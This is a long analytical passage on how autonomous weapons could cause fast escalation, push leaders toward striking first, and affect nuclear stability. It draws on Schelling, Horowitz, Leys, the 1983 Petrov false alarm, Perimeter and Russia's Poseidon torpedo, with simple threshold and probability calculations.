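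The model also shows why separate testing can mislead. If one army's weapons fire 0.8 shots on average for every shot they receive, every exchange will die out in exercises against copies of themselves. But suppose they meet a rival whose weapons fire 1.8 shots for every one received. Ten shots from the rival bring eight in reply, and those eight bring about 14 more. The exchange grows by 44 percent every two rounds, equivalent to a g of 1.2.

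Real forces would run out of weapons long before a 237-fold increase. If the first round is a single missile and the two sides have 200 between them, they will fire the last one after about 40 seconds. That limits the damage, but in this example the missiles are gone 20 seconds before anyone could intervene. People may also need more than 60 seconds to intervene, since the officer in charge of the *Gettysburg*'s battle watch went almost five minutes without ordering a ceasefire.

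The biggest simplification is treating g as constant. It would probably fall as each side lost weapons it could have used to reply, and it might rise if the software became more sensitive after the first hit. Nobody seems to have measured g for any real pair of forces.

### Fast decisions and slow weapons

Sceptics object to the two-second rounds because missiles, ships and drones take time to travel, even though a computer may decide in a thousandth of a second. A small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs 12 minutes to cover 20 kilometres. If the other side replies only when something hits it, a round includes both decision time and travel time, and most of it is travel time.

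Faster decisions are dangerous mainly where the weapons are also fast or very close. Suppose an army cuts its decision time from ten seconds to a tenth of a second. If its weapons take ten minutes to arrive, each round shrinks only from 610 seconds to about 600. If they take one second, each round shrinks from 11 seconds to 1.1, and the number of rounds in a minute rises from about five to about 54.

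Slow weapons have helped people catch errors before. Altmann and Sauer recall that sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape loaded into a warning system both caused false alarms during the Cold War. People had time to check because missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers several hours. A force that can survive a first strike gains little by responding sooner than the incoming weapons require.

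This objection is strong, but it assumes that armies will use the time. A radar may detect a launch within seconds, long before the missile lands. If software fires back as soon as it detects a launch, each round of the exchange can be short even though the missiles are slow. Commanders might have software do this if they feared losing their own launchers on the ground.

The worry is strongest in three settings:

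- **Cyber operations.** Hostile code can cross the world in under a second and doesn't run out. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that Washington would delegate authority only in things faster than human reactions, "like cyber or electronic warfare". But attackers have usually needed weeks or months to get into a well-defended network, so they can't improvise every reply.
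- **Forces in close contact.** Two swarms 100 metres apart that fly towards each other at 20 metres a second will meet in two and a half seconds. Warships that shadow each other in a crisis have more time, but perhaps not much more if they carry fast missiles.
- **Directed energy.** A laser beam arrives almost instantly, and the weapon can keep firing as long as it has power and doesn't overheat. It may have to stay on one spot for several seconds to do damage, which slows the exchange a little.

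Even in these settings, Altmann and Sauer's mechanism requires both sides to have fast autonomous weapons, as they acknowledge.

### From a brief clash to a longer war

People who worry about flash wars can accept most of this and still argue that a brief clash started by machines could lead people to go to war. Two swarms might run out of ammunition after only 20 seconds but leave a warship burning and dozens of sailors dead. Leaders would then have hours or days to think, but they would be deciding under public pressure and without a clear account of who fired first. A cyber exchange could have a similar effect if it accidentally disabled part of a rival's warning network and the rival mistook that for preparation for an attack.

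Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, opened an essay with an invented story about a flash war that ends with American and Chinese leaders authorising a limited nuclear exchange on 17 May 2024. In the story, neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons, and people still made the final decision.

This version of the argument is more plausible than one in which machines fight a war from start to finish, but it also gives people more chances to stop the escalation. On 24 November 2015 Turkish fighters shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. The pilot died, and Russia responded with sanctions, not war. A deadly incident between two armed states therefore doesn't have to lead to war, but one case can't establish how leaders would react to a larger and more confusing clash. War games such as RAND's are among the few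 sources of evidence on that question.

### Has there ever been a flash war?

There is no documented case of two sides' autonomous weapons escalating against each other faster than people could intervene. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre still treated this as hypothetical and thought large-scale war at machine speed might be several decades away. He noted that armed forces have not widely used the automatic modes of their air defences in conflicts.

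The best-known recent attacks by autonomous weapons don't fit the description either. In the July 2026 strike on Zaporizhzhia, for example, no Ukrainian machine was firing back at the drones in an escalating exchange. The closest recorded case may be the 2003 incident between a Patriot battery and an American F-16, but a person was flying the F-16, the two were on the same side, and the exchange ended after a single reply.

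Nobody has reported a runaway exchange between the two armies' AI-powered drones in Ukraine, but this is only weak reassurance. Scharre said in the same interview that people were still steering most of the drones there and that the drones weren't really cooperating. The two countries were also already fighting a full-scale war, so a burst of fire between drones would be hard to notice and could cause little further escalation. A flash war would matter most between states still at peace, and armed swarms have not yet faced each other in that setting.

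## Do fast weapons push leaders to strike first?

Fast weapons could help start a war that neither side wanted, even if no machine ever fires by mistake. A leader who expects to lose quickly if the other side attacks may decide to attack first, and the rival may be making the same calculation.

The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic analysis of this problem, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), for RAND. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot for fear that the burglar will, and the burglar can guess this and may shoot first.

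### The threshold

A simple calculation shows when fear alone makes it worth attacking. Let f be what it costs a state to strike first, s what it costs to be struck first, and p the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. The costs include casualties, retaliation and the world's condemnation. Striking first costs f for certain. Waiting costs s if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, which is p × s on average. The leader therefore gains by striking when:

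p > f/s

If f is 60 and s is 100, the threshold is 0.6. If fast weapons lower f to 40 by destroying much of the rival's force before it reacts, the threshold falls to 0.4. A leader who puts the risk of attack at 50 percent would have waited before but would now strike, even though the rival has done nothing new.

A rival's fast weapons have a similar effect because they raise s. If f stays at 60 and s rises to 150, the threshold is again 0.4. A state with slow weapons may therefore become more willing to strike first when its rival buys fast ones.

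Michael Horowitz applied this kind of reasoning to autonomous weapons in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, which describes a talk on the subject, the analysis centres on how these weapons can operate faster and can leave people with less control over battlefield choices. Speed affects f and s directly. Horowitz said at an event covered in NTI's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can lead a country to win sooner, but also to lose sooner.

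Few wars clearly began this way. The usual example is 5 June 1967, when Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Both air forces were based at a few exposed airfields, so whoever struck first had a huge advantage. Historians still dispute how likely an Egyptian attack was. Human pilots flew those missions, so the problem can arise without autonomous weapons, though autonomy could make it more common.

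### How one side's fear raises the other's

A leader also has to guess how frightened the rival is. Suppose leader A knows B doesn't want a war but will attack if B's estimate of the danger passes B's threshold. A can't see that estimate and, in a severe crisis, thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If B's threshold is 0.6, there is a 40 percent chance that B's estimate is above it, so A's p is 0.4. That is below A's own threshold of 0.6, so A waits, and B waits for the same reason. If fast weapons lower both thresholds to 0.4, each side's p rises to 0.6, which is above the new threshold, and both attack. The lower thresholds make each leader more willing to attack at a given p, and they also raise p because the other leader is more likely to attack.

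The result depends on how tense relations already are. If A is sure that B's estimate of the danger is at most 0.5, A's p is zero with the old weapons and 0.2 with the new ones, and both sides wait in either case.

Schelling's conclusion was less alarming than the burglar story suggests. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, catching the other unprepared is worth 0.5, a simultaneous attack is worth 0, and being caught unprepared is worth −0.5. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, waiting is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both sides wait, and worrying about each other's worries changes nothing. If the chance is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Both sides switch from waiting to attacking when the chance passes 50 percent, and mutual fear does not gradually make an attack more likely below or above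 that point. But this assumes that both leaders calculate calmly and know how likely the other is to attack by mistake.

Schelling did find a spiral when leaders depended on imperfect warning systems. Such a system may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. As leaders grow more worried, they want their forces to respond to weaker evidence. They then catch more real attacks but are also more likely to attack on a false alarm. This gives the rival more reason to worry, so it loosens its own rules, and both sides end up in more danger.

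This version fits autonomous weapons best, because their software needs some rule about how much evidence of an attack justifies shooting. A worried government could loosen that rule throughout its forces with a software update. The government's estimate of the danger may also come from a computer. Horowitz discussed the real risks in a March 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, and the host summarized them as having less to do with killer drones than with generals who trust their dashboards too much.

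### An accident or an order?

When a rival's weapon opens fire, a leader has to work out whether anyone ordered it to. A crewed ship at least has a captain to question. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines an American drone that attacks a Chinese air-defence radar in the South China Sea. The clash destroys both machines and their records, so neither government can find out why its own system acted as it did, and each accuses the other of starting the fight.

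Leys also shows how the same doubt could help leaders avoid escalation. In another of his scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish jet, and Moscow blames a possible malfunction. Turkey demands that the United States, its ally, take military action. Washington can't check the Russian claim but can use it as a reason not to fight, since a malfunction would leave no one to blame. Leys adds that leaders might retaliate anyway to protect their credibility.

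Which of these happens should depend partly on how often such weapons fire by mistake. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the rival has ordered an attack this week. If it has, its weapons will fire. If it hasn't, there is a 5 percent chance that one fires by mistake. Once a weapon does fire, the chance that someone ordered it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 percent, which is above either threshold in the earlier example. If mistakes were ten times as common, the chance would be about 18 percent.

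A reliable weapon causes fewer incidents, but each one looks more like a deliberate attack. Armies still have reason to avoid unreliable weapons, since more incidents mean more chances for a war to start. An aggressor whose weapons are known to malfunction could also call a deliberate strike an accident.

### When no crew is at risk

Armed forces are developing autonomous weapons partly to take large numbers of people off the battlefield, according to *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024). Leaders may then take risks they would not take with a crew aboard. In a study of India and China, Uppal (2026) lists this greater willingness to take risks, greater secrecy and faster decisions among the ways autonomous weapons could push the two countries towards escalation.

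Leys concludes that autonomous patrols could make crises over disputed territory more likely but less dangerous. He imagines an American drone that rams a Chinese drone for flying too close to a piloted jet. Each side blames the other and sends more drones, but neither has lost a pilot. He also compares two incidents from 2016. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January caused an outcry, while China's seizure of an American underwater drone in December caused little public reaction. If drones led to five times as many clashes, the overall risk of war would fall only if each clash were less than a fifth as likely to cause one. Experiments on how people react to drone losses can help test whether that condition would hold.

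In the threshold calculation, smaller losses don't necessarily make a frightened leader more likely to attack. If uncrewed forces halve both f and s, to 30 and 50, the threshold is still 0.6. The danger comes from a leader who wants something from the war. If the leader values a disputed island at 50, seizing it makes no sense when the expected losses are 60, but it does when they are 30. Removing crews may therefore do more to encourage opportunists than to frighten cautious governments into attacking.

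Replacing soldiers with robots could also make promises to allies less credible. American troops in South Korea help to deter an invasion because an attack that killed them would make it very hard for Washington to stay out. If robots took their place, Leys argues, South Korea might doubt that the United States would fight over the loss of machines, and might arm itself more heavily.

### Handing over the decision in advance

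A government can try to make such a promise believable again by programming its weapons to respond automatically. Leys considers robots near the Korean border that would strike North Korea if enough of its troops crossed. To make the threat believable, the robots would have to cut contact with their commanders as soon as a strike was triggered. But then a computer glitch or a large military exercise could start a war that nobody could call off.

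The idea goes back to Schelling, who described an ideal threat as "a little black box" containing a roulette wheel. The wheel would spin each day, with a small known chance of starting a total war, and its owner could not stop it until the rival gave in. A threat to start such a war deliberately would be hard to believe, because the war would destroy whoever made the threat. The box makes the threat believable because its owner doesn't have to decide anything. Schelling added that the more automatic the device is, the less reason the enemy has to test its owner's resolve. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, applies the same reasoning to automated retaliation today, assuming the other side knows about it.

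*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether people find automated threats more convincing, using survey experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. The researchers varied whether the threat was vague or explicitly nuclear, and whether a person or an automated system would carry it out. Explicit threats were more credible and more effective than vague ones. All three studies also found some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than those a person would carry out, though the results were inconsistent.

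The automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with vague threats, they made members of the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. The public, but not the members of Parliament, also thought automated threats were more likely to lead to accidental nuclear use. The survey was about nuclear weapons, so we can't use it to predict how a government would react to an automatic swarm, but the results do suggest why a leader might be tempted to build one.

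Strategists compare this kind of commitment to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window to force the other to swerve. This works only if the other driver sees it happen. A rival can't see a rule inside an autonomous weapon's software, and may assume that the owner has kept a way to cancel it. The owner would then have given up the ability to back down without gaining any deterrence.

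A weapon that nobody can recall also makes it harder to end a war, because a threat is useful only if the other side believes that the attacks will stop once it complies. In another of Leys's scenarios, American submersibles have orders to sink Chinese warships, and the fighting then destroys the satellites that carry their communications. Two weeks later the governments agree to a ceasefire, but a submersible that is still out of contact sinks a Chinese cruiser. The Americans have to admit that they can't recall the others, and China breaks off the talks.

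### Why a limit can look dangerous

A government that accepts all this might want to limit its own weapons, for example by requiring a person's approval before they fire at a rival's ships, but doing so alone could seem reckless. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models handle strategic choices, presents this problem from the viewpoint of a mid-sized state's defence minister. If both rivals adopt limits that each can check, they stay roughly equal and lower the risk of accidental escalation. The worst outcome for the minister is that only their country adopts limits, the rival's swarms gain control of the region, and the minister takes the blame.

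The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing the limits whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both accepted them. The threshold calculation also suggests that a limit one side adopts to calm a crisis could make an attack more likely. If the limit slows that side's response, it would lose more by being struck first and its rival would lose less by striking first, so both sides' thresholds for striking first fall.

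A requirement for human approval might also fail to reassure rivals. They can photograph a drone's wings and missiles, but not the line of code that requires a person's approval. Even if inspectors read the code, the drone's owner could remove that line hours later. Schelling saw the same difficulty with agreements about warning systems, because their safety depended on rules for future decisions as well as on equipment that others could inspect. Penn Today's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* quotes Horowitz as saying that limits on autonomous weapons would be "extremely hard to verify" with traditional methods.

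Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why promises of this kind are hard to believe even when the state making them is sincere. They discuss a future where only the United States has very powerful AI, but their reasoning also applies to weapons. A state may gain so much power that it becomes far more tempted to break its promise than it was when it made it. Its leaders may also change their minds or leave office. A software limit is easy to remove in a crisis, when the temptation to remove it is greatest.

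But Patell and Guest point out that a rival who is unsure of the threat may not need complete reassurance. In the earlier example, a leader with a threshold of 0.4 who puts the risk at 0.45 needs only a little reassurance to wait.

A limit that the rival can see may even help a state that adopts it alone. Schelling showed that each side can benefit from visibly giving up its ability to launch a surprise attack, because the other then has less reason to strike first. He compared the two sides to business partners who don't trust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business. A country could keep its attack drones several hundred kilometres from a disputed border, where satellites can see them, and leave its air defences in place. This would give up surprise without making the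 country much easier to attack. Requiring human approval for defensive fire wouldn't reassure the rival, who can't see the requirement, and the delay may make the country easier to attack.

### Does the technology favour the attacker?

The argument depends on fast weapons making it more rewarding to strike first, and there are good reasons to doubt that they always do. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn argues that defensive autonomous weapons should often be cheaper than offensive ones because they don't have to travel and their designers may know the terrain in advance. Unreliable technology may also favour the defender, who can prepare the ground to confuse the attacker's machines. In Syria, for example, Russia's uncrewed Uran-9 combat vehicle struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its sensors and weapons didn't work while it was moving.

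If cheap defences raise the loss from striking first to 80 and lower the loss from being struck to 70, then f/s is greater than 1, and a leader who wants to avoid a war gains nothing by striking first, however likely an attack seems.

Cheap drones can also help the attacker. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that small, stealthy or very low-flying weapons are hard to detect and defend against. Kallenborn adds that swarms could overwhelm air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in lorries and hit bombers parked on several airfields. People launched that operation during an existing war, but it showed how vulnerable expensive aircraft can be to a cheap surprise attack. The drones would have achieved much less against aircraft in hardened shelters, so the attack's success depended as much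 on the bombers being exposed as on the drones themselves.

Horowitz stresses that leaders dislike losing control over escalation, which is a good reason to doubt that many governments will set up automatic retaliation. It is a weaker reason to doubt that fear of being struck first will push leaders to attack, because a leader who orders a first strike has full control of that decision, while one who waits lets the rival choose the moment. The wish for control could therefore favour either waiting or attacking, depending on how much a country would lose by waiting.

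Technology can also give leaders more time. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, note that surveillance from space can show leaders what is happening early enough to ease the pressure on them. But they say the collection's experts are pessimistic overall about the short and medium term. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say the great powers kept smaller conflicts from drawing them into war during the Cold War partly because leaders had hours to make decisions, and AI could shorten that time. They also think the danger from an arms race in military AI depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

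The fear of a first strike is most justified when two rivals already expect a war and each keeps much of its force in a few exposed places. Fast weapons could then destroy that force before its owner could use it, and good intentions on both sides might not prevent a first strike. The sceptics are right to doubt the danger where forces are dispersed, hidden or well defended, because a leader whose weapons will survive the first attack can wait to find out whether it was an accident. The same two rivals could be in either position, depending on where they put their aircraft and how well they protect them. A threat to the forces a country relies on for nuclear retaliation would be the most dangerous.

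## How do autonomous systems affect the risk of nuclear war?

Autonomous systems could make nuclear war more likely even if no government lets a machine launch a nuclear weapon. Software might report an attack that isn't happening, or help a rival find the submarines and missile launchers that a country needs to retaliate. Governments might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. They might also loosen their control over nuclear launches because they fear losing a fast conventional war. A precaution against one of these dangers may not reduce the others.

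### The false alarm of 1983

Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missiles soon after launch. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that monitored the satellites. Tensions were high because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier (*Nuclear false alarm*, Physics Today).

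Petrov decided within minutes that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. Five missiles seemed too few for the start of a nuclear war, he didn't trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. In Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he also mentions "a funny feeling in my gut".

Sunlight had probably caused the alarm. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which normally reduced the background light. That night, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the satellite. This explanation is a later reconstruction. It fits armscontrol.ru's report that the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup the following year.

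It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he is often credited with doing so. The general staff had already received an automatic alert, so his superiors didn't depend on him to learn of the alarm. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* describes an expert's objection that several more layers of decision-making stood between his bunker and a launch, and that the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear weapons had exploded on its territory. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, he would have removed one safeguard and put frightened leaders under pressure, but other people would still have had to make the same mistake.

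A rough calculation shows how much Petrov's reasoning could lower the estimated chance of a real attack. Suppose that a real attack and a malfunction seemed equally likely when the alarm sounded, and that 1 real attack in 20 would begin with as few missiles as the satellite system reported, while half of all malfunctions would show so few. The chance of a real attack then falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. If the radars would detect nothing in 1 real attack in 5, but in every malfunction, it falls to about 2 percent. Petrov used a second sensor and some common sense about how wars start, neither of which the satellite system had.

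### Can software learn to recognise a nuclear attack?

Machine learning might detect launches faster than older software, but its developers have no data from real nuclear missile attacks to train it on. Horowitz points out that they would have to use simulated data. Developers can use recordings of missile tests and space launches to train a program to recognize a single launch, but they have no recordings of hundreds of missiles launched at once while an enemy interferes with the sensors.

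Trinkunas and Lin add that data on classified military networks may differ systematically from public data, so programs trained on one could produce different assessments of the same crisis than programs trained on the other. Rivals also have a reason to corrupt any data they can access.

Training data on unusual false alarms is also scarce. The Soviet system had become operational only the year before Petrov's alarm, and PBS suggests that the sun, satellite and missile fields may never have lined up as they did that day. If so, a program trained on all the satellites' earlier data would have had no example of the pattern.

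Some false alarms start outside the warning sensors. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear at the perimeter of a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alert that spread to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm that meant war had begun sounded by mistake. Trinkunas and Lin recount that an officer recognised the error before interceptor aircraft armed with nuclear weapons took off. He knew something about his own base that would not have been included in any missile-detection program.

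The main danger is that governments will trust a faster system enough to have fewer people check it. Automation bias could also lead a future officer in Stanislav Petrov's position to accept a false alarm.

Horowitz doubts that leaders who dislike losing control over escalation would fully automate early warning. This argument is weaker, as Horowitz partly accepts, for a government that expects an enemy to kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war.

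Faster detection could also lower the risk of nuclear war by giving leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and crews need ten to confirm the launch, leaders have 20 minutes left. If software cuts confirmation to three minutes, they have 27. This helps only if the faster confirmation is about as reliable as the slower one and leaders use the extra time to check it.

The risk also depends on how a military connects the software to its warning system. Software that can raise an alarm on its own adds its false alarms to those of the existing system. If it can only cast doubt on alarms, it reduces the number of false ones but may lead a government to dismiss a real attack. That mistake is less dangerous for a country whose submarines would survive the attack.

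### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Nuclear powers hide many of the weapons they would use to retaliate, mostly on submarines and on trucks that carry and launch missiles. Drones could spend days watching the roads those trucks use, while software combined the drones' pictures with other intelligence. Sensors could listen for submarines in narrow passages such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy's Task Force Ocean has tried to train software to track targets better than people can.

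A country that thought its hidden forces were becoming visible would have more reason to fear being struck first, and in Schelling's analysis that fear makes it more willing to attack. Trinkunas and Lin worry that a rival might destroy nuclear forces with conventional weapons, and expect the victim to hesitate before retaliating with nuclear weapons.

But after finding a launcher, the attacker still has to send its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. If the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the weapon takes 15 minutes to arrive, the truck could be up to 10 kilometres away, somewhere in an area of over 300 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, and a weapon that receives updates in flight could follow the truck. Those updates have to get through while the other side is jamming, moving and setting up decoys.

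The attacker also has to hit nearly every launcher at about the same time, because any that survive can fire back. The table assumes 50 launchers and independent results:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

The strikes might not succeed or fail independently. If the same tracking software guided every strike, the attacker might destroy all the launchers or miss them all. If each strike had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying all 50 launchers could then be as high as 95 percent. But nobody can rehearse such an attack on a rival's real launchers, so a leader would have little reason to believe that figure, and one surviving missile could destroy a city.

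Submarines are even harder to find. An underwater drone must be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but its size limits its battery and sensors. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so the drone has to either surface to report or use sound, which is slow and carries little data. If each sensor could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 3,000 sensors, even if their coverage didn't overlap.

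A line across a narrow passage needs far fewer sensors, but it shows only that a submarine has gone through. A week later, even at a slow 5 knots, the submarine could be about 1,500 kilometres away. Horowitz thinks that tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI.

These obstacles make a disarming strike against a large nuclear force extremely risky for now, but they protect small forces much less. If a country has only five launchers and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all five is 77 percent. A government may also overestimate its rival's ability to find its submarines, and a mistaken fear of losing them could lead it to take the same dangerous precautions as a justified fear.

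### Nuclear weapons without a crew

An uncrewed bomber that refuelled in the air could fly for weeks, and an uncrewed submarine might stay at sea for years, but nobody would be on board to notice if something went wrong. The United States planned a crew for its B-21 bomber partly for this reason. General Robin Rand, then responsible for the Air Force's nuclear bombers, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, and Russia is developing an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon.

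Russia's Poseidon torpedo is nuclear-powered and meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to an enemy's coast. It reportedly has a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres (Nilsen, 2026, *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*). In October 2025 President Putin announced a successful test in which a submarine launched the torpedo and the torpedo's reactor ran for some time. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry Poseidon, reportedly began sea trials on 17 August 2026. Russia originally planned to have the submarine in service by 2020.

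Poseidon was still not on combat duty in the second half of 2026. On 26 July, Putin said the work was in its final stage, according to the Russian state news service Vesti, and the head of the navy told RIA Novosti that the fleet already had a vessel able to carry the weapon. In October, experts quoted by the newspaper *Izvestia* expected the first Poseidons to go on duty by the end of the 2020s, according to Lenta.ru. In spring 2026, Horowitz still described a controversy over whether the system existed. The sea trials make the programme look more real, but the claims about the torpedo's performance come mainly from Russia.

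Nothing public shows that Poseidon selects its own targets, so it may not be an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. People presumably choose the target and order the launch, and the risk comes afterwards. The Chinese news site Ifeng gives its speed as 60 to 70 knots, so a journey of 10,000 kilometres would take three to four days. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the second day, recalling the torpedo could be as hard as recalling the submersibles in Leys's scenario. Russia hasn't said publicly whether the torpedo can be recalled.

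An expert in Ifeng's account says that Poseidon could also wait in the ocean and start when it receives a signal. That would shorten the journey but leave an armed nuclear weapon unattended, perhaps for months, and a false signal could start it.

Such weapons could also calm a crisis. A torpedo that takes days to arrive is of little use for a surprise attack from a distance, and Nilsen describes Poseidon as a weapon for retaliation. Horowitz argues that a country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer if some of them could stay at sea or in the air for months, and might then be less tempted to use them early. Horowitz expects most governments to reject uncrewed nuclear weapons to keep control, but admits that Russia is a large exception.

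### When a conventional war moves too fast

A government could also raise the risk of nuclear war without automating any of its nuclear systems. If its leaders feared that fast conventional weapons might kill them or cut their communications, they might adopt a policy of firing nuclear weapons as soon as sensors report an attack (launch on warning), or authorize field commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons (pre-delegation).

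Launch on warning makes false alarms far more dangerous. Suppose a country has a 1 in 10 chance of a serious false alarm each year, and its leaders would act on 1 in 100 of them. The chance of an accidental nuclear launch is then 1 in 1,000 each year, or about 4 percent over 40 years. A country that waits for an actual explosion avoids almost all of that risk. Pre-delegation increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by misjudging what they see.

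The Soviet Union's Perimeter system combined automation with a kind of pre-delegation. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, it worked like this:

1. The system detected signs of a nuclear attack.
2. It notified the general staff and waited for a response.
3. If none came, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders.
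4. It fired rockets that broadcast the launch order to officers on watch.

Perimeter didn't use machine learning, and in this version people still had a part in the launch. The American system also transmitted launch orders automatically, but only after a person had activated it.

Perimeter would have been most dangerous if it had registered an earthquake or an accident as an attack while the general staff was out of contact. But it may also have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who believe that retaliation will follow even if they die can wait to see whether an alarm is real.

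A conventional war can also damage nuclear forces by accident. Trinkunas and Lin point out that some satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An army might attack a satellite to stop it from guiding conventional missiles, and the satellite's owner might mistake this for an attempt to blind its nuclear forces before a nuclear strike. If autonomous systems speed up the fighting, the owner has less time to find out what the attack was for.

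Horowitz replies that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional defeat, often in great haste, so faster fighting doesn't have to change much. A country that loses its air force in an afternoon can still have submarines at sea, and its leaders can take a week to decide what to do. This is convincing as long as the conventional war doesn't affect the nuclear forces and their communications. But it may affect them where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, as Horowitz acknowledges. This danger seems more immediate than a sudden ability to locate submarines across the oceans, because the shared satellites already exist and no technical breakthrough is needed.

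### Which countries would take the risk?

Horowitz tries to reconcile these arguments by asking how far people's trust in a technology matches its real performance. The answer tends to change over time, in three stages:

- **Overconfidence.** People expect more of a new technology than it can do, like drivers who follow a phone's directions off a bridge. Armed forces may then rely on a warning program that isn't ready.
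- **A trust gap.** After disappointments or accidents, people trust the technology less than it deserves. In the American Civil War, Union generals kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. A nuclear power might similarly reject software that could have exposed a false alarm.
- **Calibration.** With experience, people come to trust the technology about as much as its performance justifies.

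The danger is greatest in the first stage, if enthusiasm leads governments to deploy systems that still have serious flaws. Not every technology goes through these stages, and an accident can make users distrust a technology again. Horowitz also thinks a little too much distrust could be useful in early warning, since it would make crews check the warnings.

The framework's other main claim is that the more confident a country is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the less it gains from automating its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. Horowitz therefore expects the United States to be more cautious than Russia, and expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted to take that risk. Autocratic leaders may also want to automate because they worry that their own officers would disobey a launch order.

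Horowitz says the evidence doesn't yet support a strong empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, "or even a weak one". Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo, seems to fit the theory that states are more likely to automate nuclear weapons when they doubt their ability to retaliate. But Russia already has missile submarines and mobile launchers, so its ability to retaliate looks fairly secure from outside. Its leaders may still feel insecure, but Poseidon would support the theory only if there were evidence of that insecurity besides the decision to build it.

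A fair test would measure each country's confidence separately, for example from internal documents or estimates of how many of its weapons would survive an attack, and then check which countries automated first. Russia and North Korea are autocracies, so either fear of a first strike or distrust of their own officers could explain their choices. Britain would be more informative because it is a democracy that relies almost entirely on submarines. If Britain automated more of its nuclear command after its submarines became easier to find, that would support Horowitz's explanation. If the most secure countries automated launch decisions first, that would count heavily against it.

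The three stages are easier to test. Researchers could insert false alarms into exercises and record how often crews accept them as they use the same software over several years. If the framework is right, crews will accept too many false alarms at first, then reject too many real warnings, and finally make fewer of both errors. Such exercises probably exist, but armed forces have little reason to publish the results.

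Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as dangerous automation. The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He meant analysing large amounts of data, which is very different from launching missiles. Whether this use is safe depends on how much nuclear decision-makers rely on the analysis.

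### What have governments promised?

In August 2022 France, Britain and the United States promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 wording is broader because it also covers the information that leaders receive. Under the 2024 wording, a president could decide to use nuclear weapons based solely on a machine's report of an attack.

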